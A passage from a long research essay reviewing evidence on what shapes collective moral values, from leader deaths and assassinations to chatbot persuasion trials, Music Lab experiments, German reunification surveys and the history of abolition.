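The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. In the two main tests, changes this large would arise by luck about 6% and 2% of the time. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, point out that a sudden death can disrupt a country whoever takes over, which would make leaders look more important than they are. Jones and Olken had tried to guard against this by also running their analysis without the first year or two after the death, and the results mostly held, though some were weaker. Berry and Fowler's own test doesn't rely on deaths. They shuffle the order in which a country's leaders served many times and check whether the real order fits the ups and downs of the economy better than the shuffled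 ones. The real order does fit better, and the difference is larger in autocracies. American governors affected crime and public spending but not the overall economy, and mayors had no detectable effect on similar outcomes.

Not everyone accepts the contrast between autocracies and democracies. Berry and Fowler report that Easterly and Pennings, whose *Leader Value Added* (2020) tries to estimate what individual leaders contributed to growth, found that leaders' effects vary at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. A result of "no detectable difference" could also mean either that democratic leaders have little power or that elections keep choosing people who would do much the same thing. In the second case, a randomly chosen president could still do a great deal of harm.

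### When assassins miss

In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train. Jones and Olken (2007) treat this kind of luck as an experiment in *Hit or Miss?*, the draft of a study they published in 2009. They found 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Attempts don't happen at random, since they are more common in wartime and under autocrats. But once somebody has thrown a grenade, whether it kills the leader is largely chance. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders.

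When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to have become a democracy a year later than when the assassin failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the country's rules rather than happen through a coup or similar means. Killing a democratic leader did not change either likelihood.

The results for war were less consistent. Existing small-scale conflicts were about 33 percentage points more likely to intensify if the leader died. There was weaker evidence that a leader's death shortened very bloody wars, and it made no difference to whether new wars began. Jones and Olken remark that, taken literally, this last result suggests the First World War might have started even if the attempt on Franz Ferdinand had failed. He isn't in their data, however, because he was heir to the throne, not the ruler.

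Only about one serious assassination attempt in four succeeds, and failures may make autocrats slightly more repressive. Counting both successes and failures, Jones and Olken estimate that an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, though this estimate relies on comparing countries that had attempts with countries that didn't. Like leaders' natural deaths, assassination attempts mainly make the future less predictable.

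The study also provides a rare measurement of how long a small accident's effects last. Ten years after an attempt, countries whose autocrat had died were still 19 percentage points more likely to be democracies than those whose autocrat had survived. After twenty years the gap had shrunk considerably but hadn't clearly closed, because changes of leader in years eleven to twenty were still 21 points more likely to follow the rules. So a bullet's path can evidently matter for a decade, but the figures for the second decade fit a slow return to the old course about as well as they fit a permanent change.

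### From leaders to values

None of these studies surveyed people about their values. Growth, elections and wars may influence values over a generation, but a country can become a democracy without its citizens changing their minds about religion or assisted dying. The growth results also provide little evidence about a moral question in the United States, because a president who had no effect on the economy could still appoint judges who settled the law on assisted dying for thirty years. That law might then change what people think is normal.

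The studies also change one person at a time. When Machel died, his successor came from the same party and generation, and had known the same country. By 2122, a history without AI would have replaced every leader, rival and voter, so the differences the studies measured would have had many chances to accumulate or cancel out.

We have no comparable evidence for authors and founders of movements, although they probably did more than presidents to change what people value. Slavery might not have been abolished without a few campaigners, for example. Jones and Olken could count leaders who died in office because those leaders were already famous. But historians can't identify a woman who would have founded a religion at forty if she hadn't died of a fever at twenty.

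## Controlled experiments: chatbot trials and repeated social worlds

The studies of rulers and assassins measured wars, elections and economic growth, but not people's views of right and wrong. Experimenters can ask people about those views directly. Randomised trials with chatbots estimate the AI effect, and experiments that start several groups under the same conditions estimate the spread.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

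Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Each participant read eight short scenes of mildly bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. For each scene, participants rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. The chatbot argued about the scene in four of the conversations and discussed something neutral in the other four, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenes again.

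In the moral conversations the chatbot followed a rule that nobody told the participants about. If the first rating was above 5, it tried to make the participant more lenient, and if the rating was below 5, it tried to make the participant stricter. (At exactly 5 it picked a direction at random.)

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 of the 47 participants had rated any scene low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness, and on those scenes the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the scenes paired with neutral conversation hardly changed. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the participants hadn't noticed the persuasion.

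The change between the second and third ratings was too small to distinguish from chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks. The chatbot also had less influence on how much punishment people wanted, and its overall effect on punishment had disappeared by the follow-up.

A more serious worry is *regression to the mean*. Extreme answers partly reflect a passing mood or a slip, so people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one next time, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot's rule always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings would drift anyway. The neutral scenes are a weak check on this because they mixed high and low ratings, which drift in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. If some drift remained, it would look exactly like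 a lasting effect of the chatbot, because such drift doesn't wear off.

If we take the results at face value, they also show how an average can hide a chatbot's effect. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, ratings for the two sets of scenes started 4.3 points apart and ended 2.3 points apart. If three quarters of a population's ratings started on the high side and a quarter on the low side, shifts of this size would leave the average almost unchanged. The AI effect would then be close to zero, even though opinions had moved much closer together.

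### A shift that disappeared within the hour

Most chatbots aren't instructed to change anyone's morals. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested one instructed not to recommend anything. In each of three rounds, 200 American participants read a real dilemma from an online forum, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner likes the city you live in. They wrote advice to the person facing the dilemma, then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

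AI was introduced only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which acted as a "thinking partner". The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out considerations already present in the dilemma.

The questionnaire describes people who care about various things, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles them. Rahman and colleagues combined the answers into a score for personal focus, which rises with the weight someone gives to freedom, pleasure, success and power, and falls with the weight they give to security, tradition and the welfare of others. After the conversations, this score rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the group that only read, which is between a third and a half of the typical difference between one participant and the average. The three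 chatbots had similar effects, though nobody had asked them to favour any value.

The difference was gone after the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI. The chatbot groups then scored between 0.06 points below the readers and 0.08 above them. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the readers' own score. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a leftover effect of 0.2 points. But most of the shift had clearly faded by the end of the session.

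A shift this short can still matter, because it was present while people decided what to advise. Suppose Ruth Adler asks a chatbot about a job in Cleveland, cares slightly more about her career for twenty minutes, and accepts the offer during that time. Her values may return to normal that evening, but she will still move to Cleveland, where she will meet different patients and friends.

The conversations moved people in a common direction without making them more alike. Participants reused words and ideas from their own chats, but their advice was no more similar across the group than before, and there was no sign that their rankings of values had converged. The chatbot in Hong Kong, by contrast, may have changed how much people varied without shifting the average.

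### A month of daily conversations

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could choose more than one option.

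The share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on the topic:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI on day 1 | Chose AI on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The topic seems to matter more than the habit of using ChatGPT. However, the groups already differed on the first day by more than random assignment would normally produce with about 330 people in each. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, so uneven dropout may explain the difference. When they adjusted for starting preferences, the personal and open groups still changed more.

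Whom people confide in helps determine who will influence their values later, though it isn't itself a moral value. If Ruth tells a chatbot about a dying patient instead of telling her sister, she no longer hears her sister's opinion of assisted dying.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger. It is tempting to conclude that the AI won people over. But the group sizes in the study show that about 68% of the first group had preferred an AI before the conversation started, so their preference rose by only about two points. In the other group, the preference for AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore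 comes from people who had talked with a stranger, and who found strangers less judgmental than they had expected. (The wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions, so these comparisons are approximate.)

The size of an AI effect thus depends on what people would do instead of using AI. The phrase "without AI" doesn't specify whether Ruth would have spent those five minutes with a friend, with a stranger or alone.

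### Why some effects lasted and others didn't

One likely reason is that the experiments measured different things at the end. In Hong Kong, participants rated the same eight scenes each time, so they could remember an argument about the manager or simply their earlier rating. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items in every round, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat. Someone can still think that promoting a relative isn't so terrible without caring less about fairness in general.

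The chatbots also had different purposes. A persuasive chatbot gives people reasons, which they can remember for years. A chatbot that helps people think may only draw their attention to some considerations more than others. Rahman and colleagues explain their result in a similar way, saying that recently used ideas come to mind easily only for a while, whereas a person's overall ranking of values usually changes over years.

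The month-long trial measured the effects of daily chatbot use while it continued. It didn't measure how long those effects last, because nobody questioned the participants again after the conversations stopped. Continued use may be the more realistic case, since people who like chatbots tend to keep using them. Repetition also mattered in the toy model of opinion, where a single push faded but a repeated push kept accumulating.

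Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may outlast influence from people, since earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions wears off within about three days. But their experiment included no human persuaders, and a person who argued about the same scene for five minutes might have had just as lasting an effect.

Even if the three trials agreed perfectly, we could infer little from them about 2052. An effect that keeps 99% of its strength every two weeks would look the same at the two-week follow-up as one that never fades. But only 27% of it would remain after five years, and about 0.04% after thirty.

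### The control group also lives with AI

The three main chatbot trials compared one use of AI with another. None of their participants went without AI the way placebo patients in a drug trial usually go without the drug. The Hong Kong participants talked to a chatbot in both conditions, and had been using generative AI for about two years on average. The readers in the American experiment read a text written by AI, and everybody in the month-long trial used ChatGPT.

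A trial could instead take chatbots away from some volunteers for a year, but AI would still reach them through other people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which users asked for complete messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged. The partner may never have used a chatbot. They also mention signs that members of the House of Commons use AI to help write their speeches, which a trial's control group could hear as easily as anyone else. The researchers had no comparison group, so they can't say how much any of this changes people's values.

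Suppose chatbots raise American support for assisted dying by one point through people's own conversations with them, and by another four points through articles, speeches and friends, which reach everybody. A trial that takes chatbots away from half its volunteers would measure an effect of one point, although the full effect is five.

A trial can also overstate a chatbot's effect on society as a whole. Suppose a chatbot run by supporters of assisted dying moves each user two points in favour, and one run by opponents moves each user two points against. A trial of either would find a real effect of two points, but if both chatbots reach the whole country, average opinion does not change.

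Researchers can capture some influence between people by assigning whole schools or towns to a condition, so that friends and neighbours share it. But towns in one country have the same television, courts and national politicians. Measuring influence through those would require assigning whole countries at random, and even then people would read news from other countries.

### Eight copies of a music market

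The best-known attempt to run the same history several times is Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Between October 2004 and March 2005, they ran two consecutive experiments there with 14,341 participants in total, most of them American teenagers and young adults.

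In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. These participants could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds differed only in who happened to arrive and when. The eight worlds form a small ensemble in the sense used for climate models.

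The worlds ended up with different hits. *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts's article for the New York Times Magazine, gives the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro. The song ranked 26th in the group that couldn't see download counts, first in one of the eight worlds, and 40th in another.

The worlds would have differed somewhat even without social influence, because any two groups of 700 contain different people. To measure this effect, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the group that saw no download counts into random halves and compared them. In both experiments, a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between halves. The differences between worlds stayed fairly steady as more visitors arrived, so a longer experiment would probably have produced similar differences.

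The mechanism is similar to that in the example of the new profession, where each member copies one earlier member. In the second experiment, each world produced about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song. A song with five early downloads could look like a hit, and the next visitors were more likely to try it. That experiment also listed the songs in order of popularity, whereas the first arranged them at random on the screen. With this stronger signal, success was more unequal and harder to predict than in the first experiment.

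Other features hardly varied between worlds. In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs were more dominant than among people who chose independently. The songs that did best with independent listeners rarely did badly in any world, and the ones that did worst rarely did well. Before the visitors arrived, someone could have given a definite answer to whether the market would have a few big hits, or whether one of the worst songs would come first. There was not yet an answer to which middling song would reach the top ten.

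However, the best songs were predictable only by rank. Their shares of downloads were the least predictable on the list, whereas by rank the least predictable songs were those in the middle. A song that gets 8% of the downloads in one world and 15% in another may move only from second place to first, even though its share nearly doubles. Moral opinions could behave similarly. A view might be sure to have majority support in 2052, but the size of that majority could range from 55% to 90% across possible histories, so a law that needs a two-thirds vote would pass in some and fail in others.

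### Which party would take up an idea?

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the same design to political opinions in two experiments with 4,581 participants. *The marginal majority effect*, a later analysis of when social influence fixes an outcome, describes the design. American Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with each of 20 statements on social issues. In eight worlds, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree in their own world, but not by how much. Two other worlds served as controls.

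The parties disagreed much more in the worlds with this information than in the control group, but some statements that Republicans adopted and Democrats opposed in one world had the opposite pattern in another. A pollster who had seen only one world would have found clear party positions and could easily have attributed them to deep differences between liberals and conservatives.

According to *The marginal majority effect*, a Republican lead in support for a statement sustains itself if Republicans are still more likely than Democrats to agree once people learn of the lead. The same goes for a Democratic lead, with the parties reversed. If both conditions hold, early accidents can decide which party takes up the statement.

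In an invented example, 50% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats would agree with a statement if they didn't know how others had answered. People become 5 percentage points more likely to agree when they hear that their own party agrees more, and 5 points less likely when they hear that the other party does. If the first few answers happen to put Republicans ahead, 55% of later Republicans and 41% of later Democrats agree. If they happen to put Democrats ahead, 45% of later Republicans and 51% of later Democrats agree. The original 4-point gap becomes either a 14-point gap in the same direction or a 6-point gap in the opposite direction, and either will last.

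Now suppose the natural figures are 70% for Republicans and 46% for Democrats. Even when the first answers put Democrats ahead, 65% of later Republicans agree and only 51% of later Democrats do, so Republicans soon overtake them. In this example, information about the parties can move the gap by 10 points in either direction, so an accidental lead lasts only if the natural gap is smaller than 10 points.

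This matters for assisted dying and for most questions on which people have argued for decades. If the parties' members already differ by 25 points for reasons of their own, such as religion, the first few people to give an opinion won't reverse the pattern. But Macy and colleagues' result raises the possibility that some positions that now look natural for a party began as accidents, long enough ago that their supporters have built convictions around them.

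### When false popularity corrects itself

In a later Music Lab experiment, *Leading the herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested how much people would follow a false popularity ranking. They let 12,207 participants choose among the songs and, in some worlds, inverted the true ranking so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking was partly self-fulfilling for most songs, because songs that looked popular attracted more downloads than they otherwise would have. But the very best songs regained popularity over time, and the market as a whole didn't stay inverted. People also downloaded fewer songs when the ranking was false, presumably because the songs at the top kept disappointing them.

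The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). He reanalysed earlier experiments in which the worse option had started far ahead, and found that the better one gained ground in every case. He also ran new trials with enough people for this process to finish, and the better option overtook the worse one each time.

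These results fit the arithmetic of the two parties. An accidental lead can last when the options are nearly equal, but if one is clearly better by people's own standards, enough of them choose it to erode a worse option's lead. Many songs in the Music Lab worlds were about equally appealing, which helps explain why the middle of the ranking varied so much.

It is less clear what corresponds to a "better" option in morality. If people who think carefully about slavery tend to oppose it whatever their neighbours say, then societies where it is popular will tend to turn against it. But if people judge a practice mostly by what their neighbours accept, nothing would make diverging histories converge again. The experiments can't show which is right, because they tested only whether popularity could override people's existing taste in music.

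### Groups of language models

Language models can now take the place of human participants, which makes experiments easier to rerun. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put language models into groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two models were paired and each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had a record of only its own recent meetings and no information about the group as a whole.

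The groups settled on a shared name without anyone organising it, and different runs could settle on different names. But some names won more often than others, even when models tested individually showed no preference among them. This bias came from the pattern of meetings and matches, so nobody could have detected it by testing one model at a time. A small group that always insisted on another name could also bring everyone else over once it was large enough.

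Researchers can repeat this experiment as often as they can pay for, which makes it a much better ensemble than eight worlds of teenagers, but it is much weaker evidence about human values. An arbitrary name has no merits to argue about, and these models had no childhood, church or career. They had also learned from human writing, which records only the history that happened. A simulation of America without AI that used such models would therefore probably reproduce some attitudes that people formed in the actual America.

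### From songs to convictions

Songs at Music Lab were free to download, and more than half of the participants didn't download any. Changing one's mind about assisted dying, by contrast, may mean disagreeing with a spouse or a priest. People probably resist strangers' opinions more on such matters, so the differences between the Music Lab worlds likely exaggerate how much strongly held values would vary.

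The experiment could also understate the effect. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which have advertising and media attention. Their participants couldn't discuss the songs on the site. They also couldn't found a party, pass a law or raise children, all of which can make an early lead permanent.

The spread is larger in the experiments than in a national survey because the worlds were small and every song started from zero, much like opinion in the new profession. The experiments are therefore a better guide to questions that almost nobody had considered by November 2022 than to assisted dying. If artificial wombs become practical in the 2030s, for example, the first few politicians and bishops to speak about them could determine which party opposes them. Whether the parties would disagree about artificial wombs in 2052 may well have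 an answer, even if which side each would take does not.

None of these experiments gives a rate per year. Each Music Lab experiment took in visitors for two to three months, but most of them listened to only a song or two. The differences between worlds built up over hundreds of brief visits. Nobody knows how many years of American life those visits correspond to, or whether Macy's participants still held their new opinions a week later.

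An experiment could measure both the AI effect and the spread. Suppose researchers set up forty separate online communities, gave chatbots to twenty of them and compared the two sets' moral opinions after a year. If the communities in each set had a spread of 5 points, the estimated AI effect would typically be off by about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 4 points. With only one community in each set, the typical error would be about 7 points, however many members each community had. Music Lab had more than 14,000 participants but only eight histories per experiment.

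## Divided societies and long records of value change

Laboratory groups last for weeks, which is too short for questions about how AI might change values over decades, and nobody can split a nation at random and leave the halves alone that long. But the victors of the Second World War divided Germany in 1945, and its two parts lived under opposite economic systems until they reunited in October 1990. Researchers could then ask people from both sides the same questions.

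### Forty-five years apart

In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006; final version 2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln studied how those decades affected people's views of the state. They used the 1997 and 2002 rounds of a survey that returns to the same German households every year. Respondents said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. The five possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and the researchers counted the two most favourable to the state as support for it. They classed people by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had since moved, and compared East and West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation.

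In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state in charge. The direction of this result wasn't obvious beforehand, since forty-five years of an intrusive state might have turned people against it. The gap was widest among those who had lived longest under communism. For people born after 1975 it was between 3 and 11 points, depending on the question, and for people born in 1930 or earlier it was between 21 and 49.

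By 2002 the overall gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that rate, East and West Germans would agree 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017 and found that convergence had slowed sharply. The gap on security for the sick had fallen by only 1.5 points in fifteen years, to 9.8 points, and at that rate would take another 98 years to close. The gap on security for the old would take 144 years and the gap for people needing care 208. Only the gap on unemployment was due to close soon, by about 2025. A straight line through the 1997 and 2002 results had given at most 40 years. Neither that line nor the one through 2002 and 2017 deserves much trust as a forecast,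 but the later one shows how misleading the first few years after a change can be.

Among people who answered in all three years, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln found no clear further convergence after 2002. They also looked at about 870 people born in the 1990s, who had never lived in a divided country. Those with at least one parent from the East were more inclined to favour the state, though the difference was clear on only two of the five questions. Being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference once they accounted for where the parents came from. DW's *Where does Germany stand 35 years after reunification?* (2025) reports that the gap between East and West is still wide even among the young.

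Early attitudes can also last within one life. *How Did GDR Socialization in Adolescence Shape Political Attitudes* (2025) used a long-running study in Saxony that had recorded in 1987 how strongly its young respondents identified with the East German state. More than thirty years later, those who had identified with it more strongly were more sympathetic to socialism, but no less approving of reunification. If Americans are similar, Ruth Adler's outlook in 2022 predicts her outlook in 2052 better than chance, in any history in which she is alive, but it does not come close to determining what she would think about a particular question such as assisted dying.

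### What the border inherited

These comparisons assume that West Germans show what East Germans would have been like without communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln defended the assumption by noting that incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) found from older county records that the regions had differed in many other ways. The Allies agreed on the border in London in 1944, and it mostly followed the boundaries of existing states and provinces, which had histories of their own.

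| Before the division | Future West | Future East |
|---|---|---|
| Manual workers as a share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestants, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Women in the formal labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Births outside marriage, 1937 | 6.7% | 10.0% |

A region where 40% of people voted for left-wing parties in 1924 might well have wanted more from the state in 1997 whatever happened in between. Earlier researchers missed some of these regional differences because they combined the future East Germany with rural areas further east that later became part of Poland.

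Migration then made the two populations less alike. About a fifth of East Germans moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and later surveys suggest that the people who left wanted a smaller role for the state than even native West Germans did. Suppose that 60% of people on both sides originally favoured state provision, but only 40% of the leavers did. Among those who stayed, the share rises to 65%. If 3.6 million leavers join 50 million West Germans, the share in the West falls to just under 59%. That makes a gap of about 6 points, though nobody has changed their mind. (The shares are invented, and the leavers' views would have had to pass to their children to matter much in 1997.)

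Becker and colleagues still think that communism changed people's attitudes. They put most trust in the differences between people who spent more and fewer years under it, and in the convergence after 1990. If East Germans had wanted more from the state only because people who wanted less had left, those who stayed would have had no reason to move towards the Western view once the regime was gone. But this argument applies only to the part of the gap that closed. The part that remained in 2017 could be a lasting effect of the regime, or it could predate the regime.

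Sometimes a difference that predates a country's division is hard to separate, even in principle, from the difference that the division produced. In 1937, the share of births outside marriage was 3.3 percentage points higher in the future East Germany than in the future West. By 2009 the gap was nearly 32 points, with 58.1% of births outside marriage in the East and 26.5% in the West. Communism may have amplified a habit that already existed in the East and that it would not have created in Bavaria.

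So the gap of around 15 points combines the effects of forty-five years of different schools, newspapers, employers and governments with older differences and whatever accidents happened on only one side. We can't separate these causes with only one pair of Germanys to compare.

### Do people in richer countries come to value the same things?

Surveys of many countries offer more cases, and a theory about where those countries' values are heading. Roughly Daily's *Your values become your destiny* recounts that in 1981 the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart was organising a worldwide survey to test whether people think differently once they escape poverty. He and Christian Welzel set out the mature theory in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005).

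Inglehart and Welzel argue that people who grow up unsure of food and safety tend to value order, obedience and loyalty to the group, while those who grow up secure take survival for granted and care more about choosing how to live. In their account, industrialisation tends to weaken religious authority, and the later move from factories to offices and services encourages self-expression and tolerance. Because people form many of their values when young, a country's values lag behind its wealth and change mainly as one generation replaces another. They expected some differences between countries to last, so historically Protestant and historically Confucian countries might move in the same direction and stay some distance apart.

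If they are right, most eligible histories without AI would share the same broad drift in values, as long as Americans in them stayed rich and reasonably safe. That would help settle the direction of change, though not the exact percentage in any survey.

In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported that national values had moved apart between 1981 and 2022, based on answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. According to the Overcoming Bias post *World Value Drift*, they used 40 questions, and a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation. That factor was closely related to Welzel's scale from obedience to personal freedom, and countries diverged most on questions that belonged to it. The largest divergence was over whether homosexuality is justifiable, followed by whether euthanasia is. Answers to questions nearer the sacred end of Welzel's sacred-to-secular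 scale didn't diverge any faster than the rest. This suggests that views on assisted dying, one of the running examples, are among the less stable values.

Divergence is consistent with the theory, because countries can change in the same direction at different speeds. Suppose acceptance of euthanasia rises from 30% to 80% in one country and from 20% to 35% in another. The gap grows from 10 points to 45, yet both countries move in the direction Inglehart and Welzel expected. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar income per person held similar values throughout the four decades, which gives the theory some support.

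Evidence from countries that grew richer together is harder for it to explain. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a summary of the study, compares Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020. Wealth per person rose by a similar amount in both, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children hard work became less important to people in Canada and more important to people in Hong Kong.

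Wealth therefore seems to be a fair predictor of the direction in which some values change, but a poor predictor of how fast they change. Over thirty years, what people would value can depend mostly on that speed. For example, Americans in 2052 might accept assisted dying more than they did in 2022 in nearly all histories without AI, but the share who accept it could vary widely between those histories. Most of the countries were also getting richer during the period the surveys cover, so the surveys provide little evidence about what people would value after a long depression or a lost war, and some of the eligible histories include one.

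### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Surveys began too late to record the largest changes in moral opinion. In 1750 slavery was legal in nearly every European colony in the Americas, and few people in Europe campaigned against it. By 1888, when Brazil freed its last slaves, slavery was illegal throughout the Americas. Historians disagree about how easily abolition could have failed.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition depended on particular campaigns, and that a technologically advanced world could have kept slavery. He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who examines in *Moral Capital* (2006) why a British abolition movement arose when it did. Brown points out that many people in the eighteenth century thought slavery was wrong, but that disapproval had coexisted with slavery for generations. Somebody had to turn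 the opinion into a campaign, and the conditions for doing so were unusual.

A small group of Quakers in Pennsylvania spent decades persuading their church to bar its members there from owning slaves, which it did in 1776. During the American Revolution, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery. After Britain lost, opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to show that their empire deserved respect. This is the "moral capital" of the title. Independence also took the planters of Virginia and the Carolinas out of the empire, so they could not join the Caribbean planters in resisting reform. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to oppose the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade twenty years later and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

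On this account, a British victory in 1781 could have delayed abolition by decades or prevented it. The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the Caribbean plantations were in decline after American independence and that British industrialists no longer needed them. He thought the campaigners succeeded because slavery was no longer profitable.

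The accounts disagree about whether slavery was still profitable, and this can be checked. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher used trade figures to show that the British slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Fogel, who had earlier studied a counterfactual America without railroads, worked with Stanley Engerman on slavery in the United States and found that it was profitable on the eve of the Civil War. Historians have attacked much else in their book, *Time on the Cross* (1974), but few now think that American slavery was about to collapse by itself. So the account in which slavery was already dying looks wrong.

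A more careful version of the argument is that slavery would have become unprofitable later, once factories needed educated workers who could change jobs. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did use forced labour on an enormous scale in industrial economies, but neither system lasted as long as plantation slavery, and Nazi Germany's depended on a war. These cases show that industry and forced labour can coexist for a while, but MacAskill's argument requires that they could coexist for longer.

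The other rival explanation is moral. Ideas about natural rights and religious equality were spreading on both sides of the Atlantic, and enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780. From 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, fought for and won their freedom. Perhaps one of these beginnings would have led to the same result even if London's committee had never met.

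Several societies abolishing slavery independently would count in favour of this, but fewer did so than a list of dates suggests. Pennsylvania's Quakers corresponded with London's, so the two groups were hardly independent. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after the rising in Saint-Domingue, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850, after British warships entered its ports to seize slave ships. The Dutch had commerce, cities, Protestantism and wealth, which were all supposed to produce antislavery feeling, yet no mass movement formed there, and the Netherlands kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. The Dutch case is probably the best evidence that prosperity and general moral progress weren't enough.

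Haiti is the best evidence on the other side, because its people freed themselves without waiting for a British campaign. But they did so while the French Revolution had thrown France's government into confusion, and slaveholders elsewhere became more repressive as well as more fearful in response.

How contingent abolition looks therefore depends on the date. Without the campaign, slavery would quite likely still have been legal in the British Caribbean in 1840. Whether it would be legal anywhere in 2022 is much harder to answer, because by then a later revolt, war or movement would have had many more chances to end it. The evidence isn't enough to settle the question, because after the 1830s Britain put pressure on so many other countries that no industrial society remained where slavery could be seen to end or survive without British influence.

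### Attitudes that last for centuries

If the abolitionists did change people's values by a narrow margin, the change has lasted for two centuries. Some researchers think that local attitudes can last far longer. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), compared these towns with those that had no such pogroms. The towns with medieval pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party. After 1933 they had more deportations, and their residents sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

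This claim is surprising because six hundred years is about 24 generations. If each generation kept 90% of what distinguished its town from others, only 8% would remain. To keep about half, each generation would have to pass on 97%.

The economic historian Morgan Kelly doubts that many such findings are real. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) opens with the question of whether medieval pogroms prefigured Nazi zealotry, then turns to similar claims about the slave trade and colonial borders. The problem is that neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything. If Catholic farming towns cluster in one corner of a map and Protestant trading towns in another, nearly any medieval fact that varies across the map will line up with nearly any modern one, whether or not the first affected the second.

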